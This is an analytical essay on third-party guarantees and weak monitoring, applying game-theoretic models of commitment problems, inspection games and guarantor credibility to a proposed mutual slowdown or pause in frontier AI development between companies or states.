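# Third-party guarantees and remote commitments when monitoring is weak

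## Why rivals cannot rely on each other's promises

A third-party guarantee is a promise by an outsider, the guarantor, to act if one party to an agreement breaks it. Before the First World War, several powers guaranteed the neutrality of Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) found that peace talks in civil wars usually failed when no outside power agreed to enforce the terms. A guarantee is remote when the guarantor has no forces or inspectors where the parties must keep the agreement. The guarantor gives up little by making such a promise, which gives the parties a reason to doubt it.

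Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have recently faced the problem that a guarantor is supposed to solve. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the developer Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wanted a way to stop anyone from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. That summer, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, arguing that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough. An Axios headline called the situation a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum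 grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

States are in much the same position. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two AI powers considering a joint pause. Its test case is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In Gan's model, a joint pause lowers both the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development, and neither country loses ground to the other. But each would still gain by secretly advancing while the other kept its word.

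### Two parties, four payoffs

The two parties, A and B, may be companies or states. Each can comply with the slowdown or keep racing in secret. A party gets T if it races while the other complies, C if both comply, R if both race, and S if it complies while the other races. The dilemma arises when T > C > R > S. The numbers in the table are only an illustration, with A's payoff first in each cell.

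| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | C, C (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **A races** | T, S (5, 0) | R, R (1, 1) |

If A complies, B gets 3 by complying and 5 by racing. If A races, B gets 0 by complying and 1 by racing. B therefore does better by racing whatever A does, and the same is true for A. So both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had complied.

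If both parties promise to comply, the payoffs in the table stay the same. If B believes A's promise, B expects a payoff of 5 from racing. If B does not believe it, racing still gives B a higher payoff than being the only one to stop. B also learns little from the promise, because a party that planned to cheat would make the same one. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) proved a related result about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In his game, one state makes a demand of another, and only the second state knows how much a war would harm it. Before the demand, the second state can announce anything it likes without penalty. As long as the demanding state does not randomise, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

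This argument depends on T, the payoff from cheating alone, being greater than C, the payoff from complying together, which may not hold. If C were greater, the game would be a stag hunt, in which each party wants to comply as long as the other does. Fearon thinks that two states could settle a stag hunt by talking. Gan assumes the payoffs of the AI game rather than estimating them, and some of what the companies have done does not fit the strict version, in which nobody ever complies alone. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI disclosed that it had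 paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and that this had hurt its competitive position.

So a company can bear S for a few weeks, but that is weak evidence about a five-year pause. Anthropic's delay was only partial, since Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued inside the company. He also thinks that only a law will bring about widespread compliance. Even if Anthropic does prefer C to T, its rivals cannot see that preference, so they have to plan for the possibility that it doesn't.

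### The commitment problem

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a party would gain from being believed but will later have reason to break its word. Fearon came to this problem by asking why rivals sometimes fight instead of settling. War is costly for both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. One of his answers is that rivals can find such a settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it.

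He uses the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff they may not get peace, because neither can convincingly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction sustains cooperation in many other settings, but it does not help them, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong man once may not survive to the next round.

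Each gunslinger knows exactly what the other wants. Fearon stresses that their distrust comes from the situation, so knowing each other better would not remove it. His historical example is Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power and the freedom it would give the country in the Balkans. Russian leaders did not want to be attacked while they were still relatively weak, so they might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have had reason to push harder in the Balkans even if its leaders had promised sincerely, and Austria would have had to give way. Perfect monitoring would not have saved the bargain, because Austria would still have lacked the means to stop Russia.

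Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows why fast shifts in power make all this worse. In the model, two sides divide a stream of benefits over time. Either can fight at any moment to lock in a share, but fighting destroys a fraction of the benefits. One side is weak today and will be strong tomorrow. To keep its rival from attacking now, it must offer at least as much as the rival could win by fighting, and part of that offer must be concessions in later years. By then, the rising side will be strong and will not accept less than it could win by fighting at that point. This limits what it can credibly promise today. If the most it can promise is less than its rival could take by force, the rival attacks while it is still the stronger side.

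Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts, within one period, by more than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left over once each side has received what it could secure by fighting. In the simplest case the weaker side's chance of winning a war rises once, by an amount Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, they fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2). Then a jump of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to cause a war. If war would destroy only a tenth, a jump of just over 11 points is enough. The speed of the rise matters as much as its size, because the same total rise spread over many small steps may never exceed the surplus in any one period.

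Restraint can itself produce such a shift. A state that bargains when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as a shift of power towards the rival. Fearon shows that no peaceful division holds up on its own if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If A would win 70 percent of the time when attacking and 30 percent when attacked, the advantage is 40 percentage points, so the combined costs of war must be at least 40 percent of the value of the stake to keep the peace.

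A developer or state that pauses gives its rival a chance to gain ground, and that chance is worth more when the technology is moving faster. Gan assumes that the same amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the scenario's critical period as at its start, because better AI models speed up AI research. If something like this holds, a month of undetected cheating shifts power much more late in the race than early on. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any one state develops superintelligent AI.

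Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every bargain. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about this advantage, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks such advantages more often shrink the set of workable agreements and make other disputes harder to settle. He also notes that the rising side can make an agreement possible without an outsider by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Otherwise, the rivals need an outsider who can enforce their agreement.

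### What a third party can do

A sheriff does several jobs, and it is useful to consider them separately because an outsider may be able to do only some of them.

Observing means finding out what A and B are doing. It can change the game even if the observer punishes nobody. If A learns early enough that B is cheating, A can start racing again, which moves A from S towards R and shortens B's time at T. The agreement in Gan's model works this way without a guarantor. A country that discovers a rival's secret advance in time restarts its own development. Where the victim can respond for itself, good observation may be all the outside help it needs.

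Judging means deciding whether what was observed is a violation, and so whether the trigger, the event that obliges the guarantor to act, has occurred. This is hard under Gan's pause because it allows safety research to continue, and safety research runs on the same chips as the research that makes models more capable. Seeing a data centre running at full load therefore does not prove a breach. Someone has to determine what the chips were doing, and B can claim they were running safety research.

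Punishment makes the violator worse off. In the table, cheating alone yields 5 and joint compliance yields 3, so a penalty greater than 2 that is sure to be imposed removes the temptation to cheat on a partner who complies. The fear of being cheated remains, because if B expects A to race and expects no help, complying still gives B 0 and racing gives it 1. Joint compliance and mutual racing are now both stable, and the parties can get stuck racing. Gan finds the same for the pause, where mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring makes cooperation possible.

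Compensating the victim deals with that fear. If the guarantor pays more than 1 to a party that complied while the other cheated, complying is better than cheating even against a cheat. Adding the penalty makes compliance the best choice whatever the other side does, whereas compensation alone would leave the temptation at 5. Compensation also works only if the loss can be made good. A payment is little use to a gunslinger who has been shot, or to a state whose rival has gained a decisive lead.

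A guarantee here includes at least a promise to punish or compensate if a specified trigger occurs. Mediation includes no such promise. A mediator helps the parties find terms and may leave once they sign, which does not solve a commitment problem because the terms were not the obstacle. Verification consists of observing and sometimes judging. Anthropic asked for verification in June when it called for a way for developers to confirm that others had stopped. A security assurance is a political statement of intent about another state's security, and is weaker than a duty to defend that state. A government gives an assurance if it declares its deep interest in a neighbour's safety, but a guarantee if it undertakes to cut off an attacker's trade within thirty days of an attack.

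### Distance and weak monitoring

Whether a guarantor is remote depends more on access than on distance. A government with ministries across the street from a data centre is a remote guarantor if its inspectors may not go in. A remote guarantor has none of its own people on site, but it may still have satellites, informants, customs records or the parties' own reports, and it may be able to punish very effectively through trade or finance.

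Weak monitoring and remoteness often go together, but they are separate defects. Soldiers posted around a data centre are not remote, yet they may not know what the machines inside are computing. Monitoring is weak if it misses some violations, raises false alarms, or reports violations late.

Missed violations lower the detection probability, the chance that someone finds a violation in time for a response to matter. False alarms can lead a guarantor to punish innocent parties. Suppose cheating occurs in ten of a hundred review periods. If the monitor catches six of those cases but also raises an alarm in nine of the ninety honest periods, nine of its fifteen alarms are false. A guarantor that punished on every alarm would then hit an innocent party more often than a guilty one, while waiting for better proof would let some cheats go.

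Whether proof of cheating arrives in time depends on the response window, the time between the start of a secret violation and the point at which responding no longer helps. This window can shrink during a pause. In Gan's scenario, a rival that starts six months behind and begins cheating as soon as the pause starts needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 the same catch-up takes only 5.74 months. If proof always took eight months to arrive, the leader would have four months to react to a violation that began at the start of the pause. If the violation began two years in, the proof would arrive more than two months after the rival had caught up.

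Anyone who relies on a remote guarantee therefore has to judge whether someone will notice cheating in time and whether the guarantor will then act. A party tempted to cheat makes the same judgments, since it escapes a penalty if either condition fails. If it puts the chance of timely detection at 0.6 and the chance that the guarantor then acts at 0.5, it expects a penalty three times in ten. The two chances are not independent, because a guarantor that would rather stay out of the quarrel can always find the evidence unconvincing.

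## How likely detection must be to deter cheating

A party that expects punishment three times in ten may still decide to cheat. Its choice depends on how much it gains if it gets away with it and how much it loses if it doesn't. Suppose that punishment returns a cheat to the open race, so that it ends up with R. Let q be the chance that someone detects the violation in time, and p the chance that the guarantor then acts. A party that cheats on a compliant partner gets R with probability qp and T the rest of the time, while complying gives it C. It does at least as well by complying when C ≥ qpR + (1 − qp)T, or

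qp ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so cheating is deterred only if the party expects to be punished at least half the time. If it expects punishment three times in ten, cheating gives it 3.8 on average, while complying gives it 3. With a detection probability of 0.6, the guarantor would have to punish at least five in six detected cases. If the guarantor punishes fewer than half of detected cases, even perfect detection will not deter cheating.

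A harsher penalty lowers the chance of punishment needed to deter cheating. If the guarantor could cut a cheat's payoff to −5 instead of 1, a one-in-five chance would be enough. But a guarantor may be less willing to impose a severe penalty, and a severe penalty does more damage when it falls on an innocent party. Better monitoring can also reduce T, the payoff from unpunished cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

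### Inspection games

Game theorists use inspection games to study situations where a monitor can choose when to look and a cheat can choose when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an inspection game as a contest between an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who has an incentive to break the rules. Work on these games began during the Cold War. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), in the early models by Dresher and Kuhn, one player wanted to violate an arms treaty in secret and the other had to plan the inspections.

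These games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which both players act at random. If the inspector came every month, the inspectee would comply and the visits would be wasted, but if the inspector then stopped coming, the inspectee would gain by cheating again. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and inspections that always find a violation, the inspectee is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspector comes half the time, which is the threshold derived above. An inspector who can publicly commit to coming slightly more often does better, because the inspectee then prefers to comply.

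Scarce inspections make deterrence harder. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and the inspectee can see whether it has been used. The inspectee values an undetected violation at 1, a detected one at −1 and compliance at 0, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects in the first month one time in three. The inspectee cheats in the first month one time in three, and otherwise waits and cheats in the second month only if the inspection has been used. It gets away with a violation four times in nine and gets caught one time in nine.

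### Gan's agreement game

Gan puts a price on detection and a deadline on the response. Two countries agree to pause and pay for monitoring, and then each decides whether to advance in secret. If one does, proof arrives at random at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance that it arrives within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The injured country then restarts its own programme, which leaves the cheat with R. Putting this chance into the condition above, with a response that is certain once proof arrives, gives the least monitoring that deters:

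m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the countries will accept. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, the country will join only if the total cost ηm is at most C − R, its gain from pausing together instead of racing. So m can be at most (C − R)/η, and an agreement is possible only if the minimum m needed to deter cheating does not exceed this limit.

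In the example, a country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4. If both countries pause or both advance, they share control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Joint compliance is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and cheating while the other complies is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. A country gets 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances.

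Undetected cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 more than complying, but getting caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than going undetected. A detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, is enough to deter cheating. With a window of 12 months, reaching that chance takes only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring costs 27 per unit in the example, so the countries would pay for up to 0.056 findings a month.

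This requirement is low, and meeting it protects the other country only if the deterrent works. If a country attempts a breakout anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government might attempt one because it values control more highly than its rival supposed, or because it thinks the monitors are worse than they are. Under Gan's formula for limiting the success rate, a limit of 10 percent over 12 months requires about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries in the example would pay for. At the highest rate they would pay for, a breakout still succeeds about half the time.

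The window shrinks during the pause because computing power in the example doubles every six months. Doubling the pace of research takes four times as much computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has the same distance to cover with twice the research capacity, and its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61. The time falls by less than half because at first the follower makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, which extra computing power does not speed up.

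As the window shortens, proof has to arrive more often, so monitoring reduces the countries' payoffs more. The minimum and maximum meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would be better off racing. At month 24, monitoring would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing.

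The inputs are illustrative. In Gan's variations, halving the cost of monitoring moves the end date to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If restarting takes a month, the end date falls to month 14.8. A follower six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up if it has as much computing power as the leader, and at the baseline cost this rules out cooperation from the first day. The end date is therefore a poor guide to how long a real pause would last, though the window shrinks in nearly all of these variations.

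Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in the game. In the same calibration, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The breakout would be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

### When a guarantor must act instead

In Gan's game, the injured country has a reason to punish cheating itself, because restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But the payoffs above assume milder risks than the scenario behind the model, in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has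 made a race less dangerous.

An outside guarantor could fill this gap, but only if it acts often enough. Gan does not model a guarantor, so the following calculation extends the example and is not a result from the paper. Suppose the injured country cannot respond itself, and the guarantor, on receiving proof in time, acts with probability p and leaves the cheat with the same 1.0. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring the countries will pay for gives a 48.7 percent chance of timely proof. Deterring cheating requires at least a 31.8 percent chance of punishment, so p must be at least 0.318/0.487, or about 65 percent.

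| Months into the pause | Response window in months (Gan) | Least monitoring that deters if the response is certain (Gan) | Lowest affordable p (extension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 65% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 73% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 84% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 98% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | none |

A guarantor that acts four times in five can support the agreement only until about month 10. If it acts half the time, it cannot support the agreement at all, because deterring a cheat would take 0.084 findings a month, which would cost each country 2.28, more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Cheaper monitoring would help in that case. It would not help if p, the chance that the guarantor acts, were below 32 percent, because cheating would be profitable even if detection were certain.

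These figures would be lower if the guarantor could hurt the cheat more than a restart would. If it could push the cheat's payoff down to 0, the 65 percent at the start would fall to 45 percent. The figures also assume that the guarantor charges no fee. Whether real guarantors are this reliable depends on what they gain by acting.

### False alarms

Gan's game has no false findings, and the paper lists this among the omissions that could make agreement harder. Suppose a monitor has a 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a violation each month, independent of other months. Over a 36-month pause, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52 percent. If a single alarm ends the agreement, the pause is more likely than not to collapse even if both countries comply.

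The countries would take this into account before joining. In the worst case, where a false alarm wipes out the whole gain from the pause, the expected gain falls from 1.5 to 0.72. The cheapest monitoring that deters cheating costs 0.86 at the start, so neither country would sign. This worst case overstates the damage, since a pause that collapses in month 30 has already delivered much of its benefit.

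Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, an honest party punished with probability f expects 3 − 2f, and a cheat punished with probability q expects 5 − 4q. Complying is better only if q is at least 0.5 + 0.5f, so each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of false punishment raises the detection probability needed for deterrence by 5 points.

One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two consecutive ones in 36 months is only a little over 1 percent. But they may not be independent, because a safety experiment that looks like forbidden training this month will probably look like it next month too. If one false alarm makes another in the following month 50 percent likely, with the overall rate still at 2 percent, the chance of two in a row rises to about 17 percent.

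Waiting for a second alarm also uses up the response window. A monitor that produces 0.056 findings a month, the most that the countries in Gan's example would buy, has a 49 percent chance of finding a violation within 12 months. If the findings are independent, the chance of findings in two successive months during that time is about 3 percent. Requiring a second alarm would therefore protect honest countries but deter almost nobody. The rule works better where a violation leaves lasting traces, so that a second look usually confirms the first, or where the first alarm gives inspectors the right to visit, a right that a remote guarantor lacks.

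A cheat can also exploit a limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers how inspectors could check naval reactors by measuring antineutrinos, particles that reactors give off. The inspectors must keep false positives below 5 percent, so the host country can choose the arrangement that forces them to set the highest alarm threshold, which lowers their chance of detecting a real diversion. The paper therefore looks for a detection probability that the inspectors can reach whatever the host does. A guarantor should likewise judge its monitors by their worst-case performance rather than their average, because a cheat may be able to choose the conditions in which they perform worst.

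### Triggers and forgiveness

If alarms are sometimes false, the parties need a rule for what to do after an alarm. Economists have studied this problem in cartels, whose members also promise restraint and can cheat in secret. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to hold back output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls when someone overproduces, but also when demand is weak.

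The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then limit output again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a period of lower profits more likely. The agreement holds when the extra profit from producing a little more exactly equals the expected loss from the added risk of triggering competition.

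In the equilibrium that Green and Porter describe, no firm ever cheats, so when the price drops, the firms know that weak demand is the cause. They punish anyway, because otherwise a firm could expect to overproduce without being punished. A period of punishment therefore does not prove that a firm cheated or that the agreement has failed.

When alarms are noisy, temporary punishment can preserve much more cooperation than permanent punishment. Suppose that A and B earn the payoffs from the table every month and care about later months as much as the present one. The monitor raises an alarm in 2 percent of honest months and 20 percent of months in which someone cheats. If punishment is permanent, an agreement that nobody breaks lasts 50 months on average before a false alarm ends it. But the shortest punishment that makes a month of cheating unprofitable is a return to racing for seven months.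 With that rule, the parties cooperate about 88 percent of the time, indefinitely.

Other researchers applied this reasoning to states. Riezman, in *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information*, considered countries that agree to lower tariffs but can still protect their industries by hidden means. They use the level of imports as a trigger, because they can see trade but not all the barriers to it. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, counted imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the sources of uncertainty that complicate efforts to slow an arms race. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), Downs and Rocke treated arms control as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each state must decide how much apparent cheating to tolerate before responding, and how long to keep up the response. Misread signals will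 keep restarting the race if it tolerates too little, but the more it tolerates, the more its rival can safely cheat.

*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment that tested Green and Porter's theory. Monitoring was a key factor in helping participants to collude, but permanent price wars described their behaviour better than the temporary ones in the theory. People may therefore be less forgiving than the theory requires, and a written agreement that fixes the length of the punishment in advance might help.

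Forgiveness also works only if the parties can survive being cheated. A cartel member that overproduces for a month takes some profit from the others, and a few months of competition can cancel its gain. But if a secret advance gives one party a decisive lead, the others cannot cancel it by racing for seven months and then returning to the agreement. Trigger strategies therefore work better against small violations, such as exceeding a computing limit by a few percent, than against a breakout.

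Firms in Green and Porter's cartel model cannot single out a suspect, so they all suffer when the price falls. A guarantor that can withhold trade or finance from B alone can avoid punishing A, if it knows which of them cheated.

### Why states refuse transparency

Downs and Rocke assumed that monitoring would sometimes miss cheating. A state could remove the doubt by letting the other side inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states don't do this because inspectors who can see whether a state is arming can usually see other things too. For example, an inspection that shows a base has no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it.

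In their model, state B may arm in secret, and state A may respond with war or an arms build-up, or offer B a better settlement in return for restraint. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter B from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible if reassuring A requires more openness than is safe for B.

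Coe and Vaynman also prove that if openness had no effect on security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. They reason that perfect monitoring would leave A no worse placed against a cheating B than it would be without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. In Gan's model, openness gives away no secrets, but countries can still fail to agree because they have to pay for monitoring out of a limited gain. The two models are compatible, since Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspectors as negligible and Gan leaves out the harm openness can do to security. A real AI agreement could face both problems at once.

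Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence could not confirm from outside that the programmes had stopped, having missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. So the inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

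Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany remained militarily inferior, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered the building of large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

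These cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 percent of global arming over the past two centuries, so the problem is important. They are still a few selected cases, and governments that fear exposure have reason to give respectable excuses for refusing inspections. But Iraq shows that an honest state may also refuse them. A guarantor that treats every refusal as proof of cheating will punish some states that have kept their word.

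According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when the restricted activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place alongside other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. A data centre is a hard case because forbidden training can resemble permitted research, and the same building may hold commercial or military secrets.

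An outsider might ease the trade-off by inspecting more than it reports. If inspectors from a third country could look inside B's data centres and tell A only whether B was complying, A would be reassured without learning B's secrets. This would require B to believe that none of the inspectors was working for A, and A to believe that they had really looked.

### Keeping the monitor honest

Paying someone to look for cheating is hard when only they know what they saw. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) designs a contract for this situation. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can make one up without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

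Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage. American airport security similarly projects images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens.

In Rahman's example, a monitor checks whether an employee is working, which takes effort equivalent to losing 1 in pay. Suppose the owner secretly tells the employee to be idle one time in ten. The monitor gets 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting idleness. A lazy monitor who always reports work earns 1 on average, while one who checks earns 2, or 1 after subtracting the effort, so checking is just worthwhile. Rarer tests disrupt less work but require larger rewards. If the owner ran the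 test only one time in a hundred, the payment for correctly reporting idleness would have to rise to 100.

For an AI pause, the equivalent would be to run decoy violations in declared data centres without telling the inspectors, and to judge the inspectors by whether they found them. This would also give the guarantor a measured detection rate instead of an assumed one. But someone at the data centre would have to know about the decoy. Rahman acknowledges that the contract is vulnerable to collusion, since the employee can tell the monitor what the owner said. A country that meant to cheat would gladly tip off the inspectors about every decoy, because they could then pass every test without looking for real violations.

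Adding a second layer of inspectors may not help, because they can be corrupted too. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies a line of guardians who watch one another, have no ethical motives and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours. Monitoring is impossible in this setting as long as rewards and punishments are limited in size. This bleak result comes mainly from the assumptions. Inspectors who take pride in their work or would be ashamed to be caught lying can break the chain of bribes, so it matters who chooses them and who employs them afterwards.

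A guarantor with no inspectors on site may have to rely on insiders, whom a cheat can threaten as well as bribe. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a principal who depends on one informed person's reports about someone who may be corrupt. If the principal intervenes only after a report, each intervention reveals to the culprit that the informant has talked, which makes threats of retaliation effective. The principal can protect the informant by sometimes investigating without a report, although this means investigating some innocent people.

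## Why a guarantor would keep its word

An outside guarantor has a commitment problem of its own. Before anyone cheats, it benefits from being believed, because it never has to carry out a threat that works. Once someone has cheated, it must decide whether to spend resources on punishment that comes too late to prevent the violation.

Its decision depends on three quantities. Let V be the guarantor's stake, meaning how much better off it will be if it acts than if it lets the violation stand. Let L be the loss it suffers if others see it renege, and K the cost of acting. The guarantor keeps its word when

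V + L ≥ K.

Suppose two neighbouring states agree to limit a dangerous technology, and a third state in the region guarantees the agreement. A race nearby would disrupt the guarantor's trade and threaten its security, so V is 6. It would lose 3 by reneging, and K is 7. It acts, because 6 + 3 is more than 7. Now suppose the guarantor is on another continent. The race matters less to it, so V is only 2, and sending forces is harder, so K is 9. It would still lose 3 by reneging. It stays out, because 2 + 3 is less than 9. It would act only if it lost at least 7 by reneging.

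These numbers are invented, and distance does not always have this effect. A faraway state may care a great deal about a race that endangers everyone, or it may be able to punish a cheat with little harm to itself. If the distant guarantor can withhold computer chips that the cheat cannot buy elsewhere, K might fall to 4, and the guarantor would then act.

Weak monitoring lowers both V and L. If proof arrives late in the response window, acting may achieve little, so V is small even for a guarantor that cares about the agreement. Reneging damages the guarantor's reputation only if others know that a violation took place. If there is an even chance that they will, the expected loss is 1.5 instead of 3. The distant guarantor with the chips then compares 3.5 with 4 and does nothing.

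The parties have to guess at all this in advance. Suppose they know V and L, but K is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 12. The guarantor then acts with probability 0.7 if V and L add up to 9, and 0.3 if they add up to 5. In the extension of Gan's example, the guarantor had to act on at least 65 percent of timely proofs at the start of the pause and 84 percent a year later. If V is 2, L would have to be at least 6.5 at the start and 8.4 after a year. So a distant guarantor with a small stake is believable mainly because of what it would lose by reneging.

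### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them politically if they later back down. For example, a president who publicly promises to punish a treaty violation will face angry voters if he then does nothing. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Leaders can also sink costs by taking a step, such as mobilising troops, that they have to pay for now whatever happens later.

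Tying hands raises L, the guarantor's loss from reneging. Suppose the distant guarantor makes a pledge so public that L rises from 3 to 7. It would now act even with a stake of 2, because 2 + 7 equals the 9 it would lose by acting. It loses nothing by making the pledge as long as nobody cheats.

Sinking costs works differently, because money already spent is gone whether or not the guarantor acts. A pure sunk cost doesn't change V, L or K, but it can reveal how large V is. Suppose the parties can't tell whether the distant guarantor values the agreement at 6 or at 2, and that the agreement is sure to survive if they believe the guarantee. A guarantor that pays 3 in advance then gains 3 overall if its stake is 6 and loses 1 if its stake is 2. Only a guarantor with the larger stake would pay, so the parties can tell from the payment which kind they have. With a stake of 6, the guarantor would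 also be just willing to act, since 6 + 3 equals 9.

Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely. Both results make sense if a pledge does a leader no harm until someone challenges it. The leader loses nothing if the opponent gives way, but otherwise can no longer back down without losing much.

Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. If a half-hearted pledge convinced people, guarantors who did not mean it would make it too, and people would stop believing it. Fearon calls it a puzzle that real leaders sometimes seem to bluff anyway. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) models how bluffing can succeed. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning if war comes. It therefore both sinks costs and ties hands,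 and an opponent who sees troops moving can't be sure that their government means to use them.

The idea of tying one's hands is older than Fearon's model. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten war over distant interests by making retreat impossible or too damaging. Reiter lists several methods that Schelling and others described, including binding treaties, brinkmanship, small forces stationed abroad, and giving a mad leader or a computer the power to start a war.

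An automatic response would remove the guarantor's decision, so it would not matter whether V + L exceeded K. It would also punish an innocent party at the first false alarm. Having someone check the evidence first might prevent that, but that person could also choose not to respond.

### Does reputation carry over?

L may be large if letting down one partner makes all the others doubt the guarantor. Suppose the distant guarantor has ten other agreements, each worth 2 to it. If reneging on this one would destroy 35 percent of the others' total value, L is 7, enough to make it act. If only one of the ten partners cares, and the agreement with that partner loses half its value, L is 1. President Lyndon Johnson defended the war in Vietnam by arguing that if the enemy drove the United States out, no nation could have the same confidence in American promises again.

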